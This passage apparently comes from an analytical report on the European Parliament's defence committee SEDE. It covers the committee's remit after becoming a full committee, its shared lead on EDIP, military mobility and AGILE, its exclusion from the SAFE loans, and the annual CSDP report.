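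SEDE's industrial responsibilities are the most valuable, because the Parliament makes law in this field. They include defence research, joint production, creating a single market for defence and measures to strengthen the defence industry. SEDE bases its claim to lead on a law like EDIP on these responsibilities. Its remit also covers measures under the European Peace Facility, but it can only monitor them.

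AFET kept the common foreign and security policy. The decision removed the CSDP and the subcommittee from the first item on AFET's list of responsibilities and left the other items unchanged. Because defence is part of foreign policy under the treaty, AFET can still claim an interest in most missions. SEDE oversees only the parts of the diplomatic service that run the CSDP. The decision also requires SEDE to cooperate with other committees, naming only AFET.

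The decision fell short of what the Parliament had asked for in February, because it did not change the entries for ITRE, the Budget Committee or the transport committee. The Parliament wrote a new list of subjects for the defence committee but left most of the competing claims in place. To make room for the health committee, by contrast, it rewrote the environment committee's entry and moved subjects such as pharmaceuticals out of it.

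### How the wording protects other committees

Several phrases in SEDE's entry seem designed to reassure the committees that might have lost work. The most important limits SEDE to the CSDP and "related defence-exclusive measures". The entry uses this expression three times, but the decision does not define it. The decision refers to Article 42(2) of the treaty, which covers the gradual development of a common defence policy and does not use the expression. Other items cover only "defence-specific" research and agreements, or industrial cooperation intended "for exclusively military use". These limits are most useful to ITRE, which can argue that a measure with any substantial civilian purpose falls outside SEDE's remit.

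The transport committee received more explicit protection. SEDE is responsible for infrastructure for military mobility, except for projects on the trans-European transport network (TEN-T) and "dual-use transport infrastructure". On those, it may only advise the transport committee "when appropriate". The exception is large because a railway bridge strengthened to carry tanks will normally carry freight and passenger trains too, and so counts as dual-use. SEDE remains responsible for protecting such infrastructure from foreign threats and for infrastructure that serves only the military.

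A small drone that can inspect power lines or find targets for artillery illustrates these limits. If the European Defence Fund pays to develop a military version, SEDE has a strong claim to handle the law behind the grant, because this is defence-specific research. If Horizon Europe, the EU's civilian research programme, pays for the drone's navigation software, ITRE has the better claim, even if armies are likely to be the main buyers, because the software also has civilian uses and the measure is not exclusive to defence.

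SEDE could try to rely on a broader passage at the start of the decision, which makes the committee responsible for defence industry funding that "contributes to the objectives of CSDP". Better navigation for military drones might well contribute to those objectives. But the passage is not part of Annex VI, and a civilian research grant is hard to describe as defence industry funding.

In September 2025, ITRE adopted draft legislation to open Horizon Europe to civilian technologies with potential military uses. According to ERA Portal Austria's *ITRE backs proposed measures to boost EU support for security and defence* (2025), the same draft raised funding rates for smaller companies in the European Defence Fund. That change alone would have fitted SEDE's list, but the Commission combined it with changes to civilian programmes, which made it easier for ITRE to claim the whole bill.

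## What the full committee has done since January 2025

Since its upgrade, SEDE has shared the lead on three defence laws, which the rules did not allow when it was a subcommittee. It also adopts its own reports. But it had no part in the largest EU defence measure of 2025, a loan scheme worth up to 150 billion euros, because the governments passed it under a treaty article that gives the Parliament no vote.

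### The first weeks

The political groups had named SEDE's members by late January, according to the European Parliament's *Composition of Parliament’s new committees released*. The members elected Strack-Zimmermann as chair at the first meeting, on 27 January 2025. She had also chaired the German Bundestag's defence committee from 2021 to 2024. Table.Media reported that she wanted SEDE to play a "comprehensive role" as political observer, budgetary actor and legislator.

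AFET and SEDE already disagreed about who would contribute to a white paper on defence that Andrius Kubilius, the new defence commissioner, was preparing. Kubilius was due to discuss it with SEDE the day after the committee's first meeting. The European Parliament adopted a resolution on the white paper on 12 March, a week before the white paper was published. Kubilius gave SEDE the counterpart at the Commission that supporters of the upgrade had wanted, but AFET had not agreed to let SEDE alone deal with him.

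In February, 24 members of SEDE visited the European Defence Agency, which helps governments develop military equipment together. According to the agency's *European Parliament’s SEDE committee visits EDA* (2025), no delegation of MEPs had visited before. The agency's chief executive, Jiří Šedivý, called the committee's members "co-legislators". But a subcommittee could have made the same trip, and Šedivý had already appeared before SEDE in December 2024, so the visit is better evidence of growing interest in defence than of new powers.

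### The European Defence Industry Programme

EDIP was the first test of whether full status would give SEDE a real part in making law. ITRE and AFET had been unwilling to give up the file, but by mid-March SEDE and ITRE each had a rapporteur, as reported in Agence Europe's *European Parliament activates urgency procedure for European Defence Industry Programme* (2025). SEDE's was Raphaël Glucksmann, a French Socialist, and ITRE's was François-Xavier Bellamy, a French EPP member.

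SEDE and ITRE led together under the joint committee procedure. According to the European Parliament's *European Defence Industry Programme and framework of measures* (2025), AFET gave only an opinion, as did the committees on budgetary control and the internal market. On the European Defence Fund, SEDE had depended on personal contact with ITRE's rapporteur. This time SEDE's own rapporteur helped draft the Parliament's position, and its members voted on it. The rules also entitled Glucksmann to help lead the Parliament's team in the talks with the Council.

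Some members tried and failed to postpone the committees' vote until June to renegotiate a rule on European components, Euronews reported. The committees passed the text on 24 April 2025 by 70 votes to 46, with 8 abstentions. They then voted by 90 to 20, with 5 abstentions, to open talks with the Council, so a good number of members who had not backed the text still supported negotiating on it.

Under the disputed rule, EDIP would fund only products with at least 70 per cent of their components, by value, from the EU or associated countries. The European Parliament's *MEPs push for a more ambitious European defence industry programme* lists other measures that members backed:

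- European defence projects would need at least six member states, or four if those states were highly exposed to a conventional military threat.
- A central catalogue of defence products would help to increase demand across the EU.
- A separate instrument would support Ukraine's defence industry and help integrate it with the EU's.

It is hard to say how much of this came from SEDE, because the two committees adopted a single text. ITRE had about twice as many seats, so SEDE's members could not have carried a joint vote alone. But members usually vote with their political group rather than their committee, which makes the difference in seats less important.

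The April vote also bears on Waszczykowski's warning about extra bureaucracy. The second committee did not make the Parliament slower than the Council, which still had no position when the committees voted. Bellamy said that the outcome "seemed impossible to achieve just a few weeks ago". But the speed may be due less to smooth cooperation than to the urgency procedure, which the full Parliament had approved on 13 March at the EPP's request. The Commission had proposed the law in March 2024, and the dispute over who would lead may have delayed work on it before the urgency procedure began.

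On 16 October 2025, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached a deal on EDIP. Four days later SEDE and ITRE approved it by 94 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs approve interinstitutional agreement on EDIP programme* (2025). The full Parliament approved it on 25 November, and EDIP is now law as Regulation 2025/2643.

SEDE had less success in securing money. In February Strack-Zimmermann had promised that the committee would push for an appropriate budget for EDIP. The proposed 1.5 billion euros was small compared with the 106 billion that member states invested in defence in 2024. In a statement attached to the law, the Parliament and the Council invited the Commission to explore ways of adding to the budget, but they did not commit any more money.

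### Military mobility and defence innovation

SEDE shared the lead again, this time with the transport committee, on new rules for moving troops and equipment across the EU. The two committees adopted a position on 23 June 2026 by 49 votes to 9, with 4 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs in favour of facilitating military mobility* (2026). Members want faster digital permits for military transport, a special system for crises and a pool of equipment that countries can share. The co-rapporteurs were Michał Szczerba and Roberts Zīle. By early July the committees had decided to open talks with the Council, according to the European Parliament's *Military mobility* (2026), but these had not begun.

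An equal share of responsibility for the new law was a better result for SEDE than its advisory role on dual-use transport infrastructure might have suggested. The law deals largely with permits and military movements, and less with building roads and bridges, which probably strengthened SEDE's claim.

The third law would create AGILE, a programme for quick defence innovation in artificial intelligence, quantum computing, robotics, space systems and other technologies. SEDE and ITRE adopted a joint position on 25 June 2026, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs back new EU defence innovation programme* (2026). Members proposed simpler rules for start-ups and smaller companies, and wanted Ukraine to be able to buy any product the programme supports. The Parliament and the Council still had to agree on a final text.

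AGILE has been a defence programme from the start, intended for armed forces and defence contractors, which probably explains why SEDE got a share of the lead. ITRE, which had led on the 2025 Horizon Europe bill, could have argued that AGILE belonged to it alone because many of these technologies have civilian uses.

SEDE did not lead alone on any of the three laws, as one would expect, since it gained new responsibilities without ITRE or the transport committee losing any. This arrangement gives defence specialists a vote and keeps the expertise of the other committees. But it does not bring defence files together in one place, which the Parliament had asked for in February 2024, so a company interested in EDIP, AGILE and military mobility would still have to follow three committees.

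### The SAFE loans

The Commission proposed Security Action for Europe (SAFE) on 19 March 2025, seven weeks after SEDE's first meeting. Under SAFE, the EU borrows up to 150 billion euros, guaranteed by its budget, and lends the money to member states for joint arms purchases. SAFE is a hundred times the size of EDIP, but governments have to repay the loans.

The Commission based the proposal on Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, an emergency clause under which the Council decides without the Parliament. This clause, rather than the restrictions on the Parliament's role in the CSDP, excluded the Parliament from the decision. EDIP also concerned weapons, but the Parliament was a joint legislator on it because it rested partly on Article 173, which covers industrial policy.

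The Parliament did get a hearing on the budget. The European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)* describes two meetings, on 8 April and 21 May 2025, under a procedure for examining the cost of emergency measures. The Parliament's delegation concluded that the EU would have to hold part of its budget capacity in reserve for 35 years from 2036, when governments start to repay the principal. The delegation could not block SAFE, and the Council adopted it on 27 May.

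The Council also set SAFE's rules on where arms come from, which it could do without the Parliament. No more than 35 per cent of a product's cost may come from parts made outside the EU, Ukraine and a few other partner countries. A month earlier, SEDE and ITRE had voted for a limit of 30 per cent in EDIP. The Council had to negotiate EDIP's limit with the Parliament.

The Committee on Legal Affairs, not SEDE, led the Parliament's response. In April it unanimously found that Article 122 was the wrong legal basis, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament’s Committee on Legal Affairs considers use of Article 122 inappropriate*. On 24 June it voted 20 to 0, with 3 abstentions, to ask the Parliament's President, Roberta Metsola, to take the Council to the EU's Court of Justice (Eunews, 2025). The Parliament decided to sue on 20 August, one day before the deadline.

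The Council of the EU's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union* (2025) summarises the Parliament's two arguments. The first is that SAFE pursues defence industrial policy and so belongs under Article 173. The second is that the Council did not adequately explain its choice of Article 122. The first argument matters more for SEDE because, if the Court accepts it, similar schemes will have to go through the Parliament, where SEDE could claim a share of the lead role.

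Sixteen members, almost all from the EPP, protested on their own account in a written question that criticised the effect of the legal basis on the Parliament (Gomart, Bellamy and colleagues, 2025). Christophe Gomart sits on SEDE, and Bellamy was ITRE's rapporteur for EDIP. The members did not need SEDE to be a full committee to submit the question.

The Court had not ruled by May 2026. That month Kubilius told Anna Zalewska, a Conservative MEP, that a defeat would not automatically suspend SAFE (Bonini, *Kubilius*, 2026). The Parliament has asked the Court to keep the scheme in force. If the Court annuls the regulation but grants this request, SAFE would continue until the Parliament and the Council pass a replacement together.

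The Parliament's request protects governments that have already planned purchases, but it also means that much of the lending would be settled before a victory in court gave MEPs a say over the replacement. Nineteen member states had applied for loans by the end of November 2025. The EU completed the first round in October 2026 when it approved a loan for Hungary, according to Euronews' *Brussels approves Hungary’s €5.4bn defence loan* (2026).

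The Parliament may well lose its challenge to SAFE. Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, accepts that the scheme's objectives resemble those of industrial policy but expects the Court to uphold the scheme. She also thinks emergency procedures are becoming normal, which reduces the Parliament's involvement. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a website on constitutional law, similarly traced the Commission's use of emergency powers without the Parliament to the pandemic and the energy crisis.

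If Chieze is right about the Court, the Commission could use Article 122 again to raise money for defence quickly. SEDE's status as a full committee would then make no difference to the largest sums. The Parliament would have had no vote on SAFE even if SEDE had taken over every defence file from ITRE.

### The annual defence report

Because of the upgrade, SEDE now votes on the Parliament's annual report on the CSDP and sends it directly to the full Parliament. AFET adopted the last report under the old arrangement on 30 January 2025, three days after the new committee first met. That text, the European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2025), still asks the diplomatic service to report to the "Subcommittee on Security and Defence". SEDE adopted the next report in December.

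| | Annual report 2024 | Annual report 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | AFET | SEDE |
| Rapporteur | Nicolás Pascual de la Parte (EPP) | Thijs Reuten (Socialists) |
| Committee vote (for–against–abstained) | 55–19–1 | 23–9–3 |
| Vote in the full Parliament | 399–198–71 | 395–197–70 |
| Date of that vote | 2 April 2025 | 21 January 2026 |
| Paragraphs in the committee's text | 162 | 86 |

Both reports won just under 60 per cent of the votes in the full Parliament, so the change of committee does not seem to have affected support. The vote counts come from Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls for better defence preparedness* and the European Parliament.

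It did change who prepared the text. Of the 35 members who voted in SEDE in December, only 16 had voted on the previous report in AFET. SEDE no longer has to take its full members from AFET.

SEDE's report was also about half as long. In his explanatory statement to the version SEDE adopted, the European Parliament's *Report on the implementation of the common security and defence policy* (2025), Reuten wrote that his conversations with outsiders had influenced its shape. He said they wanted forward thinking from the Parliament, but many admitted knowing little about the annual report. His list of those consulted included NATO, the diplomatic service, the Commission's defence department and two think tanks. Pascual de la Parte's list for the earlier report had included many companies, such as Airbus, Boeing and Indra. The two rapporteurs probably account for these differences more than the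 committees do.

SEDE's members used the report to ask for a larger role. They wanted their committee to lead the scrutiny of EU defence programmes and to receive regular information from the High Representative and the defence commissioner. They also asked for intelligence briefings for members with the necessary clearance, and for closer work with the defence committees of national parliaments. The report could only request these changes, and SEDE still lacked the information it wanted after becoming a full committee. AFET had made some of the same requests a year earlier, when its members complained that they lacked the information to scrutinise PESCO projects properly.

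In its resolution of January 2026, the Parliament again called for a permanent headquarters for EU operations. Like earlier resolutions, it does not bind governments. The diplomatic service said in 2022 that it searched these reports for ideas, and it may still do so, but Reuten's experience suggests that many people who work on European defence do not read them.
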